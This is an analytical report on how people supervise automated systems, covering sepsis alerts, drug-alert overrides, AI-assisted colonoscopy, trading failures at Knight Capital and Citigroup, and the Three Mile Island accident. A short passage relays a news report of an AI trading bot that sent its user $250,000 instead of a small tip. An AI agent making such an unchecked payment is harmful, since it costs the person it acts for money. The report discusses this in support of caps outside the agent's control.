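Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* cites an estimate that mortality rises by about 8% with each hour of delay in treatment. Many hospitals therefore use software that checks patients' records for early signs of sepsis.

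When a nurse enters a patient's vital signs or a laboratory reports a blood result, the software calculates a risk score and shows an alert if the score crosses the hospital's threshold. Someone then has to see the alert, examine the patient and decide whether an infection is likely. If so, a doctor orders tests and antibiotics, a pharmacist may have to prepare the drug, and a nurse gives it.

Calculating the score causes little of the delay. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which its developer says 731 US hospitals use, produces a new score every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test, depending on the health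 system. That would give staff enough time to act if they trusted the alerts.

Staff have good reason to doubt the sepsis model. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Single high scores were much less reliable, and staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 of them to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap at another hospital, where 14.5% of flagged patients but only 4% of high scores were true positives. Evaluating the model once per patient makes it look more useful than it seems to a nurse who sees every alert.

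The model also misses some of the fastest cases. On the developer's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, where the share was 30%, an alert that caught 60% of the remaining cases would catch only 42% of all sepsis cases.

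These error rates explain why sepsis software alerts clinicians instead of starting treatment itself. If it started antibiotics automatically at the same threshold, it would treat roughly three to seven patients without sepsis for every one with it. A dose of antibiotics can't be taken back, whereas an oxygen controller can correct a poor adjustment a few seconds later.

### Sepsis alerts in use

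Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model before independent tests showed that it performed poorly. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites a validation in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its positive results were correct.

A system called TREWS seemed more promising. It monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals, and among those with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours. But the clinicians chose which alerts to act on. They may have responded sooner to patients with obvious infections, who were also easier to treat, or on well-staffed wards, where they had more time. The researchers could adjust for recorded differences, but not for everything a doctor noticed at the bedside. In May 2026 the FDA cleared a sepsis tool from Johns Hopkins,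 according to epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026).

Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing similar patients with and without an alert. Their effects on treatment have varied widely.

| Setting | Measure | Without alert | With alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One emergency department, with a message to a pharmacist | Median time to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
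| Thai hospital | Antibiotics within one hour | 60.1% | 68.4% |
| Wards in five Saudi hospitals | Intravenous fluids within 12 hours of an alert | 6.8% | 14.4% |
| Four children's emergency departments | Antibiotics and fluids within one hour of suspicion | 38.9% | 39.0% |

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes the first two. The alert with a pharmacist cut the time to antibiotics by about 40 minutes, and patients spent 1.6 more days alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks. In Thailand, the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. Staff there were already fast, so an alert had less delay to remove. Sending the alert to a particular person who could prepare the drug may also have helped in the pharmacist study.

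The Saudi trial, SCREEN, was much larger, with 60,055 patients. It ran the same software on every ward and switched wards from hidden to visible alerts in a random order. According to Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2025), nurses acknowledged visible alerts for 73% of flagged patients and doctors for 72%. But within 12 hours, only 14% of flagged patients had a lactate test, which can show that tissues are short of oxygen. Some of the missing tests were probably unnecessary, because many flagged patients did not have sepsis. Still, as with bedside alarms, staff can acknowledge an alert without acting on it.

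In SCREEN, 3.2% of patients died with visible alerts and 3.1% with hidden ones. After adjustment for differences between wards and periods, visible alerts were associated with a 15% lower risk of death. The adjustment was necessary because wards switched to visible alerts while the COVID-19 pandemic was changing who came to hospital. COVID-19 patients made up 11.8% of admissions in the visible-alert group and 5.2% in the hidden-alert group. The lower risk is still less convincing than it would be if it appeared in the raw figures, because a different statistical model might have changed the result.

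Visible alerts were also associated with more cardiac-arrest calls, more patients starting dialysis or similar treatment, and more *C. difficile* infections, which antibiotics can cause. These possible harms could result from treating more people, or from differences between patients that the adjustment missed.

The children's trial found no improvement, but its main measure counted time from when a clinician suspected sepsis. If an alert made someone suspect sepsis an hour earlier but treatment then took just as long, this measure would show no benefit. The trial also found no difference in how many children developed shock, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit or harm. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports that clinicians considered the alerts valuable and unobtrusive, and that the departments were still using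 them six months later.

Results can differ even within one health service. Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, studied four groups of English hospitals. Mortality among patients with serious infections fell in all four after they introduced digital screening, but only one showed a significant drop linked to the alerts after adjustment for earlier trends and differences between patients. Staff thought alerts worked better on general wards, when an emergency outreach team was available day and night, and when staff did not have to attend to several alert systems at once. A more accurate score would not provide these conditions, which all affect whether somebody is free to respond.

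AI can also help after the emergency is over. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* randomly assigned 66 emergency physicians to ordinary feedback or to quick feedback from a language model that had reviewed their patients' records. The model's feedback improved compliance with a standard measure of sepsis care, but 30-day mortality did not differ significantly. Part of the improvement may have been better documentation, because the largest gain was in the fluid requirement, where compliance depends heavily on what doctors write down.

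### What an override rate means

Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as a dangerous drug combination or a dose too high for a patient's kidneys. An override here means that the doctor prescribes the drug despite the warning. Doctors override most alerts in some systems, but the rate alone does not show whether they are right to do so.

The rate depends on how many alerts are useful and how doctors respond to each kind. If r is the share of alerts that are useful, m the share of useful alerts that doctors override and c the share of useless ones that they override, then

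override rate = rm + (1 − r)c

Two hypothetical hospitals can have the same rate for very different reasons.

| Out of 100 alerts | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Useful alerts | 10 | 60 |
| Useful alerts overridden | 2 | 42 |
| Useless alerts overridden | 78 | 38 |
| Override rate | 80% | 80% |

Hospital A has poor alerts and should remove most of them, though its doctors wrongly override only two. Hospital B has better alerts, but its doctors ignore most of the useful ones. A hospital can have both problems if useless alerts cause alarm fatigue, which leads doctors to ignore useful alerts too.

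To distinguish these cases, reviewers must examine patients' records and judge both the alert and the response. They must also include accepted alerts, because a doctor can be wrong to change a good prescription. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 200 overridden alerts and 182 accepted ones in this way. Twenty-eight of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The hospital in this study looks more like Hospital A. However, the researchers chose 20 drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the hospital's other alerts may have been better.

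By contrast, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors and other prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney alerts in an outpatient system, and that reviewers considered only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. Most of the appropriate overrides involved a temporary dip or fluctuation in kidney function. If the sample was typical, about 55% of all the kidney alerts ended in an inappropriate override. But the sample came from only 35 prescribers, so the true share could be quite different.

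The 40 prescribers who each saw more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the others averaged 70%. Alarm fatigue or differences between their patients could explain the gap. A doctor who treats many people with chronic kidney disease will see the same warning repeatedly and may already have dealt with it.

Even a careful review does not measure harm, which a hospital would also need to know to apply the break-even condition for overrides.

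### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Doctors who use AI every day may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves.

In a 2025 Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four centres. Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had recorded.

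The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the drop. The patients could have been different, detection could already have been falling, or the time of year could have mattered. A comparison group of centres that did not introduce AI would have helped test the last two explanations. However, in an earlier experiment doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used AI, which is a plausible mechanism for the drop.

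*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian study, followed the same 13 doctors before, during and after they used AI. It measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
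| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. But the results for the experienced doctors were compatible with a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

The studies also measured unaided work under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors go back to working without it. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI much, since it did not improve their detection rate, and so lost little skill. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning over about a year and a half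 could have hidden a loss.

The Polish situation is more relevant to hospitals because if the AI fails during a working day, the doctor has to continue immediately, without weeks to regain old habits. Researchers could test the effect of such a failure by switching the AI off for randomly chosen procedures in a department that normally uses it, then comparing the results with those of similar doctors who have never had it.

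Starting with AI may affect doctors differently from adopting it later. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained without it. The first group later did better on quality measures, but the study included only six doctors.

### Failures too rare for a trial

A trial can show within weeks that a controller keeps oxygen in range, because it collects thousands of readings from each patient. Serious failures are much rarer. If a particular failure never occurs among the 152 adults who had the device in SAVE-O2 AI, its true rate could still be as high as one patient in 50. A failure that affects one infant in 1,000 could easily not occur in the larger trial in infants, which had 539 in the automated group.

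Comparing harms between groups takes many more patients. Researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a device doubles a harm from one patient in 1,000 to two. None of these closed-loop trials was nearly that large, so the insulin results can be convincing on time in range and still leave the risk of ketoacidosis uncertain.

Trials also test devices under closer supervision than they may receive later. The adults in SAVE-O2 AI had a second sensor connected to central monitors, and the researchers excluded patients whom they expected to need more breathing support soon. A hospital that removes the second sensor or uses the device for less stable patients cannot rely on the trial's safety record. The trial by Franz and colleagues had four serious software incidents but no apparent harm to the infants. This may have been because the faults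 were harmless or because nurses corrected the oxygen in time. If nurses prevented the harm, the same faults could be more dangerous in a unit with fewer nurses.

Recalls and adverse-event reports can reveal rarer failures because they draw on everyone who uses a device. But investigators cannot calculate a failure rate from these sources without knowing the hours of use, and the sources leave out failures that nobody recognised. A report may list a loose tube as the cause of ketoacidosis without recording when the first alarm sounded or when the parent woke up. Device logs could supply much of this information if they recorded the time of every sensor fault, alarm, fallback and manual change. Investigators could then work out whether the supervisor had too little time to prevent the harm or had enough time but missed the warning.

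## Investigations of trading failures

Exchanges and brokers record orders and trades to a fraction of a second, so investigators can often tell when a trading system went wrong, when the first warning appeared and when somebody acted. US and British regulators have published such timelines for the crash of 6 May 2010, Knight Capital's losses in 2012 and a mistaken sale at Citigroup in 2022. The steepest part of the 2010 fall was too fast for anyone to stop, but staff at Knight and Citigroup had much longer and still acted late.

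### The crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices were already falling on bad news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, and the fund wanted protection against losses on shares it already held. The US futures regulator (CFTC) and the SEC jointly released these findings that September in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

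The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in that minute, it would try to sell 900. This rule makes sense when high volume means many people want to buy. That afternoon, however, fast trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the fund had previously taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts.

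Meanwhile, buyers withdrew, and by 2:45 the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. Duffy (2010), chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange, described what happened next in testimony to the US Senate. The price fell 12.75 points, or just over 1%, in about half a second as several traders sold 1,100 contracts worth about $60 million. For less than a millisecond, the gap between the best buying and selling prices was 26 times its usual width. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to recover.

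No supervisor could have intervened during that half second. Five seconds is also too short for a person to work out why a market is falling, so if the pause helped, it probably did so by giving traders and their programs time to place new buy orders.

The pause applied only to the futures. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop after a large price move, so that staff could assess the market before resuming. So many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier. Stopping an automated system so that a person can check it can therefore protect the firm but harm others in the market.

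Researchers disagree about how much the fund's order mattered. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reviews several explanations. Nanex, a market-data company, analysed the fund's trades and concluded that its program did not use up the available buy orders and did most of its selling after the market bottomed. The regulators' figures support the second point, as the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. But those 35,000 contracts were worth $1.9 billion, a large amount to sell while buyers were withdrawing.

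CME Group (2010) replied to the joint report that the fund's sales were genuine hedging and that its own markets and safeguards had worked properly throughout the day. CME Group owned the exchange, so it had an interest in that conclusion.

Other explanations concern the structure of the market. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs that market makers, the firms that offer to both buy and sell, faced a growing risk before the crash of trading with people who knew more than they did. Biais, Foucault and Moinas argue that slower traders face the same risk when others can process news faster, and that this can endanger the whole market. Cespa and Foucault describe a vicious circle in which prices become less informative as trading dries up, which makes traders even less willing to trade. In 2015, US authorities also accused a trader in London of contributing to the crash by placing large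 sell orders without intending them to be filled. The trader pleaded guilty the following year, but how much the orders contributed is also disputed.

These explanations imply different remedies. If the fund's order was the main cause, a minimum price in its program might have prevented the crash, and a person at the fund had up to 13 minutes to notice that the program was selling into a falling market. If buyers would have withdrawn anyway, nobody at the fund could have prevented the crash, and only a control on the whole market would have helped.

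### Knight Capital and the code from 2003

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. One of its systems, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), SMARS still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the system and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

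In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace an older function, Power Peg, and reused the flag (a marker on an order) that had once activated that function. On any server that still had the old code, the flag would start Power Peg again.

| Time | What the system did | What people saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | Seven of eight servers received the new code | A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work |
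| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | Began sending emails that named the error "Power Peg disabled" | Staff received 97 of these before the market opened but did not act on them |
| 9:30 a.m. | The eighth server began sending child orders without stopping | Senior staff saw a large position building up |
| Next 45 minutes | Sent millions of orders | Technicians looked for the fault and removed the new code from the seven good servers |
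| About 10:15 a.m. | Stopped sending the orders | Knight held billions of dollars of unwanted positions |

Customers had placed only 212 parent orders, from which SMARS made four million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. It lost more than $460 million. Other investors were affected too, because in 37 of the stocks Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

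The first email arrived 89 minutes before the market opened, which gave Knight plenty of time to prevent the harm. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Only someone who already knew what "Power Peg disabled" meant and why it mattered would have recognized them as a warning.

Once trading began, people noticed the problem quickly but could not diagnose it. The unwanted shares appeared in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff could not easily tell where they had come from. Their main monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them. The screen also lagged during heavy trading, when staff most needed it, and some of its figures were therefore wrong.

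The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they would have passed that limit in about a second. Knight already had a control that automatically shut down some strategies in one trading group when losses exceeded a limit, but SMARS had no such control. Knight's limit on order prices did not help either, because it did not cover orders received before the market opened.

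The attempted repair made matters worse. The technicians may have suspected the new code because it was the most recent change, but that code had kept the seven other servers from running Power Peg. After they removed it, the same flag activated the old code on those servers too.

Staff could have disconnected SMARS without diagnosing the fault. If the positions grew at a steady rate, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited them to about $740 million instead of $6.65 billion. It would also have interrupted customers' legitimate orders, which may be one reason staff hesitated, although the SEC did not report why they kept it connected. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

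Knight had also missed an earlier chance to improve its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not check whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

Knight settled the 2012 case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called it the first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

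### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

Automated limits at Citigroup stopped most of an order that a trader had entered incorrectly. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes the error, which occurred in the bank's London trading business on 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday. The trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset the risk from a client's order. The tool that could have calculated the basket was unavailable, so at 8:54 a.m. the trader entered the order directly into the order system, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

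The trader then checked the basket's value in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by their price. But the price feed was not working, so the system had replaced the missing price with −1. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the figure the trader expected for a sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

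At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the warnings were for hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were for soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. The warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list and did not give the basket's value, because the system lacked the price data to calculate it.

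A second box then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, nearly 3,400 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK". The first box was clearly poorly designed, since its 711 lines would take almost 12 minutes to read at one a second. But the second box gave the crucial number in a short table, and the trader still missed it. The trader dealt with both boxes in less than a minute but could have taken longer, because the orders could not go ahead without the trader's approval.

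| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Stopped on entering the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Not suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The automated limits blocked or suspended about 94% of the basket's value. The algorithm also limited the sales by dividing each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, so most of the shares that the limits had let through were still unsold when the trader cancelled. Even so, Citigroup sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended and lost $48 million. A European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

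The people responsible for monitoring the orders did not stop them. The team that normally watched them was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. Between 8:56:40 and 8:56:46, that desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, a rate that would count as an alarm flood in any control room. It did not pass the alerts on. As the market fell, its staff answered clients' questions, called other desks and read the news to find out why, but they did not at first connect the fall with one of Citigroup's own orders.

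A separate risk team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader noticed the problem at 9:07 while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The risk screen should have shown a position of about plus $1.1 billion, but it showed minus $800 million and was changing quickly. The trader went back to the order system, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 9:10:30. Noticing the problem took ten minutes, and diagnosing and stopping it took three and a half, so better detection would have saved more time than a faster way to cancel.

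A hard limit on the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup had used one on its New York desk since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but had never introduced it in London. Another control suspended sales of a stock if its price moved by more than a set percentage. The bank had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

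Traders may also have stopped heeding the soft warnings because they appeared so often. After a smaller incident in 2020, a trader on the same desk reported that the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. That year, auditors found that managers were not checking whether traders had good reasons to override soft blocks. As a result, the bank could not tell whether traders were ignoring poor warnings or useful ones.

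Citigroup's London business did not dispute the FCA's findings, and its fines from the two regulators came to £61.6 million.

### Do automatic pauses calm a market?

The recovery after the 2010 futures pause is weak evidence for such pauses, because prices might have recovered without one. Researchers learned more from March 2020, when the pandemic triggered the US market-wide circuit breakers four times. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade association, studied trading before and after these halts. It found that after trading resumed, on average, share prices stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. The association's members operate circuit breakers, so independent evidence is especially valuable.

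*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results for the same halts. Prices became more volatile right after the market reopened, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. Exchanges reopened at noticeably different times. The study still concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market. Both sets of results could be right if the first minutes after a halt are turbulent and the benefits come later.

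A circuit breaker could also cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, which pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices in March 2020 seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold, but the exchanges' association found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

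Faster falls near the limit are weak evidence of a rush to sell, because researchers see them only on days when the price reached the limit. Even if a price moves at random and nobody reacts to the limit, on the days when it gets there, its average distance from the limit shortly beforehand is roughly proportional to the square root of the time left. The price is therefore about twice as far away on average with four minutes left as with one, so it moves as far in the last minute as in the three minutes before it. The fall appears to speed up even though no trader has rushed to sell. A better test would compare these days with equally bad days when no limit was close.

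The trading halts in March 2020 do not settle the question either, because nobody knows how far the market would have fallen on those days without them. According to New York Stock Exchange figures quoted by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, the market stayed near the 7% threshold for most of the rest of the day on three of the four days. On 16 March it stayed there until noon but later fell almost twice as far.

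China's experience suggests that badly chosen limits can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main share index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. Within four trading days, the market had reached both limits twice and lost more than 10% of its value, and China suspended the rule on 8 January. The limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two US limits, so after the first halt anyone who needed to sell that day had a strong reason to hurry. However, Chinese shares might have fallen sharply that week under any rule.

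South Korea's limits are also further apart, at 8%, 15% and 20%. When its main index, the KOSPI, fell by more than 8% on 28 July 2026, the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes and then held a ten-minute single-price auction, under rules described in Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). It had already restricted trading by computer programs that morning. The index fell by more than 8% again the next day, triggering at least the eighth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Investors were selling chip makers' shares partly because they doubted that heavy spending on AI would pay off. A halt gives investors time to think, but they may still want to sell afterwards.

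The March 2020 and Korean halts followed news, not machine faults. A halt may be more useful after an error, because someone can find and cancel the mistaken orders. Fifteen minutes would have been enough for Citigroup's trader to discover the mistake before selling much more. But a fall of about 4% would not have triggered the US or Korean market-wide halts, so the bank's own limits had to stop the error.

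### A payment by an AI agent

People now also let AI agents handle their money. K99.1FM's *What happens to your money* (2026) relays a report by the financial website Finder about an AI trading bot that sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip. Finder warned that users are responsible for such mistakes. This brief news item is much weaker evidence than a regulator's investigation, but the error resembles Citigroup's because both amounts were thousands of times too large, or nearly so.

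Citigroup's algorithm sold the shares gradually, so the trader still had time to cancel most of the order, but a single payment may already have gone through by the time somebody notices a mistake. The owner of an AI agent can reduce this risk by requiring approval above a certain amount or by capping each payment, provided the cap is outside the agent's control.

### Errors that never become public

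Regulators tend to investigate failures that cause large losses or disturb a market. If staff stop a faulty program after ten seconds, the firm has little reason to publish what happened. Suppose that 100 trading programs malfunction and supervisors stop 95 of them before they do serious harm. If regulators investigate only the other five, supervision will have failed in every published case, even though it succeeded 95% of the time. Needless interventions usually don't become public either. A firm therefore cannot use investigations to work out how often overrides are correct or wrongful, which it would need to know to judge whether a right to override is worthwhile.

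The PRA's notice gives a rare view of smaller incidents because its investigation covered four years of Citigroup's controls. In May 2018, a client asked the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff saw that the purchase had been rejected, split it in two and sent one part before the market closed, but they did not see that the sale had been rejected as well. Their purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million. The intervention was quick and reasonable, but it caused the loss because staff did not know about the rejected sale. Their monitoring system did not link the two orders or rank alerts by size.

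In November 2020, a trader noticed that a $12.5 million basket was taking too long to trade. The trader consulted a colleague, found that a software update had added unwanted price limits, and removed the limits, so the loss was minor. Successful interventions like this rarely become public.

In the third incident, in May 2021, Citigroup's software sent about 600 orders a second for one stock. The exchange, acting as an independent check, noticed at 2:27 p.m., and the bank stopped the orders by 2:45, after it had sent more than a million. If the rate was constant, the fault would have started about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed it. The bank's own monitoring did not detect the fault because a software bug had switched off the control that detects duplicate orders, along with its alerts.

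Investigators can also be more certain about some missed opportunities than others. A $4 billion limit would clearly have blocked a $444 billion basket. It is much harder to know whether Knight's staff would have understood the emails if told to read them. The SEC concluded only that acting on these messages could have prevented the losses, and it did not report how many similar emails staff received on an ordinary morning. If they usually received hundreds, another 97 might not have stood out.

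## Investigations of industrial accidents

Official investigators reconstructed four industrial accidents in which supervision failed in different ways. At Three Mile Island, operators overrode a safety system that was working correctly. At Milford Haven, operators received more alarms than they could read. In Ohio, the alarm software had stopped working without the operators knowing. In Spain and Portugal, the final collapse of the power grid happened too fast for anyone to respond manually.

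### Cutting back the cooling at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor system rose. A relief valve opened to reduce it but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, reconstructed the sequence.

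| Time since the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | The relief valve opens |
| 8 seconds | The reactor trips automatically |
| 13 seconds | The valve should close but sticks open |
| About 2 minutes | Emergency injection of cooling water starts automatically |
| About 4½ minutes | Operators stop one injection pump and cut back the other |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close a backup valve, which stops the leak |

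The operators reduced the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if they had left the injection alone. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, reports that about 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute. The reduced flow replaced less than a third of that loss, while full injection would have supplied about three times as much water as was escaping.

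Two instruments misled the operators. One was a light on the control panel that went out when the valve should have closed, but it showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. Nothing on the panel directly showed the valve's position.

The other misleading instrument measured the water level in the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that keeps the reactor system at the right pressure. According to a talk printed in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine as *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979), operators learned to watch this level closely because a high level meant that the reactor had enough water. That rule works as long as the rest of the system is full. But the open valve was at the top of the pressuriser, so water surged towards it while steam formed elsewhere, and the level rose even as the reactor lost water.

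The operators feared that the pressuriser would fill completely and lose its cushion of steam, which would make the pressure hard to control. If the system had been too full, cutting back the injection would have been the right response.

Some evidence pointed the other way. The pressure was falling while the level rose, and the pipe beyond the relief valve was hot. However, the valve had been leaking before the accident, so the operators were used to high temperatures there. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. Managers and engineers also had trouble working out what was happening, and one operator testified that a supervisor arriving to relieve the shift had suggested closing the backup valve.

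Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* argues that the operators made all their errors after the plant had left the conditions that engineers then understood. The commission also blamed their training for the decision to cut back the injection. The operators had more than two hours, and more time would not have helped much while they still believed the level reading. They needed an instrument that measured how much water was in the reactor itself.

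Under British guidance, the design should prevent operators from disabling a safety system that is responding correctly during the first half hour after a fault. The operators at Three Mile Island intervened in less than five minutes. A lock on the injection controls would have protected the core, but it could also have prevented operators from stopping an injection that really was unnecessary.

### The crew that closed the valve

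Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Devanney's *A Little Background* describes a similar start. The operators had no direct indication that the valve was open and assumed it had closed. The pressure fell, emergency injection began and the pressuriser level rose quickly.

This crew also interrupted the injection but then closed the backup valve, and the event ended without core damage, according to BTW Media. The President's Commission put the delay in closing the valve at about 20 minutes, compared with 142 at Three Mile Island. No automatic system had isolated the leak, so the crew prevented harm that the automation would have allowed to continue.

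The reactor was also running at only 9% of full power, so the crew had less heat to remove and more time before the core was in danger. The same 20-minute response might have been too slow at full power without injection.

Davis-Besse is also the best evidence that the operators at Three Mile Island were not unusually careless. The crews at both plants saw the water level rise and the pressure fall, and cut back the injection. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox understood the danger and called for clearer instructions to operators 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, but his warning never reached the operators.

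### A shut valve and 275 alarms

Operators at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales had several hours to find a blockage. According to *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a note from the Direction risques chimiques at Belgium's labour ministry, a thunderstorm disrupted the whole site on the morning of 24 July 1994, and staff shut down every unit except the catalytic cracker, which broke heavy oil into lighter products.

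A few hours before the explosion, a low liquid level caused several valves in this unit to close. When the level recovered, one stayed shut, although the control room display showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in but could not leave by its normal route, so columns and vessels overfilled.

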